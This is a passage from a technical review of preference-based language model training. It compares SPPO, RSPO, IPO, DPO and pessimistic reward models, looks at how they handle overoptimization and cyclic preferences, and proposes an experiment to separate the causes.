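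The two rules are so close partly because they usually select the same response. Hosseini and colleagues found that in 73.8% of their samples of 64 responses, the response with the highest average also beat every other response individually, so the Nash policy always gave that response. They argue that this agreement reflects their particular data and that a simple average has no guarantee in the remaining cases.

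The remaining 26.2% of samples provide one of the few available figures on how often cycles might matter among real chat responses. This figure is an upper limit on how often the pairwise model found no overall winner, because in some of those samples a response other than the one with the highest average may have beaten all the others. It describes the model's preferences, not people's. With 64 responses, the best one has to win 63 comparisons. Even if a true ranking existed, independent errors in 0.5% of those comparisons would make the best response lose at least once in about 27% of samples.

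### Keeping a Nash-style method near its starting point

If Nash-style training can overoptimize, methods that limit how far the policy moves should improve it. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, tested this by adding a penalty to SPPO, which has no pull towards the original model. Their loss is

SPPO loss + λ · R(π, π_ref),

where R measures the distance from the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the Mistral model, the best version combined two forms of KL divergence. One discourages responses that the starting model would rarely give, and the other discourages dropping responses that it gives often.

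Tang and colleagues first ran ordinary SPPO for more rounds than its developers had. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval peaked at 29.2% in the third of nine rounds and declined in the later ones. With the penalty, the same model reached 35.4% after three rounds, and its answers averaged 2,286 characters, only slightly more than SPPO's 2,163. The penalty also raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 50.5% to 51.8% with a Gemma model.

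PairRM labelled the responses both with and without the penalty, so the preference signal could represent cyclic preferences equally well in both cases. For Mistral, the penalty added about as much as SPPO's lead over the iterative DPO model that SPPO's developers trained. Replacing PairRM with the much larger GPM added only 0.44 points to the Llama model trained with the penalty.

Overoptimization is a plausible explanation for SPPO's decline, but Tang and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Demonstrating it clearly would require evidence that win rates under PairRM kept rising while independent measures of quality fell. Without that evidence, cyclic preferences could also explain the decline, since the policy could have been cycling and happened to be moving away from responses that beat AlpacaEval's fixed opponent.

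The size of the gain is also hard to explain. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings. If that were true here, the best round of ordinary SPPO should have come close to the penalised model, but it was six points behind. The penalty may have improved training in some other way. Tuning may also have contributed, since Tang and colleagues searched for the best penalty and strength for each model but used SPPO's default settings for their longer run.

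### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Another approach is to make the reward model pessimistic, so that it gives low scores to responses it can't judge reliably. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this while keeping the reward scalar. In its experiments, PPO without a KL penalty exploited an ordinary reward model. With a pessimistic reward model, PPO didn't need the penalty, and it found good policies that a KL penalty would have ruled out for being too far from the starting policy.

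*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same principle to best-of-n sampling. Its method builds on Random Network Distillation, which treats a network's prediction errors as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The paper proves that such caution improves on plain best-of-n sampling in a simplified model, which it describes as an aid to intuition rather than a realistic picture of language models.

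Pessimism works well even though a pessimistic scalar still can't represent a cycle, which suggests that cycles aren't the main cause of reward hacking. Pessimism could also help pairwise models by reducing the estimated win probability of unfamiliar responses. Both kinds of model need protection because training can move the policy beyond the data the models learned from.

### The case for a bounded objective

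Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, offer a better argument for general preferences than a blanket claim that pairwise models can't be exploited. As Rafailov and colleagues summarise it, DPO's loss always rewards a wider gap between the two responses, so the KL constraint doesn't effectively restrain the policy. IPO instead uses a squared loss with a fixed target for that gap.

The problem is easiest to see with two responses that the reference model gives equally often. Under the BT formula, a response that wins with probability p has a reward advantage of log(p/(1 − p)). As p approaches 100%, this advantage grows without bound, so a KL penalty of fixed strength can't cap how strongly the optimal policy favors the better response. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so an objective based on win rates has a limit. The table shows how many times more often the optimal policy gives the better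 response than the worse one. The KL weights are again 1 for the BT reward and 0.25 for the win rate, which is measured against the reference model.

| Probability that the better response wins (%) | Ratio with a BT reward | Ratio with a win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 99 | 99 | 7.1 |
| 99.9 | 999 | 7.4 |
| 100 | No limit | 7.4 |

The last row is the usual situation in preference data. When only one person has compared two responses, the observed win rate is 100%, even if the next ten people would have split evenly. DPO's loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain about such a pair. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues use, IPO's loss is

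(β · gap − 1)²,

where the gap is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios. It is smallest when the gap is 1/β and rises if training goes further.

The summarisation experiments support this argument. IPO usually stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. With the largest model, IPO showed little or no overoptimization. Nash-style methods based on win rates may share this advantage.

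But this advantage comes from the bound, which would be just as useful if everyone ranked all responses in the same order. The two-response example contains no cycle, and IPO couldn't represent one anyway, because its loss, like DPO's, depends on differences in a single implicit score per response. A developer could also bound a scalar method directly, by squashing the reward as described earlier or by assuming that some labels are wrong. If DPO's loss allowed for a 10% chance that each label is wrong, it would be smallest at a gap of log(9)/β, or about 2.2/β, instead of always falling as the gap widens.

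A bound on the objective doesn't remove the need for good data either. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a poor response can lead DPO, IPO and a related method, χPO, to a very bad policy, even when the data cover the good responses well. This happens because staying close to the initial model doesn't make training pessimistic enough about responses with little data. Repeated training weakens the bound further. SPPO's win rates are bounded in every round, but the changes accumulate across rounds, and its scores still declined. The iterative IPO run in the SPPO experiments also got worse after its first round.

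### Separating the three causes

No published study seems to have varied preference cycles, label noise and optimization strength independently in the same experiment. The studies of overoptimization vary model size and training length but don't measure cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* improves the labels and enlarges the dataset at the same time, and it doesn't include a matching pairwise model. Hosseini and colleagues compare BT and pairwise models on the same training data, but they change the rule for choosing a response along with the preference signal, and their 128 samples put only mild optimization pressure on either model.

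Gao and colleagues' design could separate the causes if the gold model included a cyclic term whose strength researchers could set, including to zero. They could then add random errors to a chosen share of the labels, train scalar and pairwise proxies of equal size on the same pairs, and optimise policies against both until quality fell.

If a pairwise proxy did better than a scalar one even with the cyclic term at zero, it would have some advantage other than representing cycles, such as reading both responses together. If its lead grew with the cyclic term, that growth would measure the harm from fitting cyclic preferences with a scalar. Repeating the comparison with more label errors would show whether pairwise models are also more sensitive to noise, which is possible because they can learn false cycles that a scalar can't represent.

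Such an experiment would show how strong cycles have to be before they matter for training. Finding out whether people's preferences over chat responses are that cyclic would require repeated human comparisons, which nobody has yet published.
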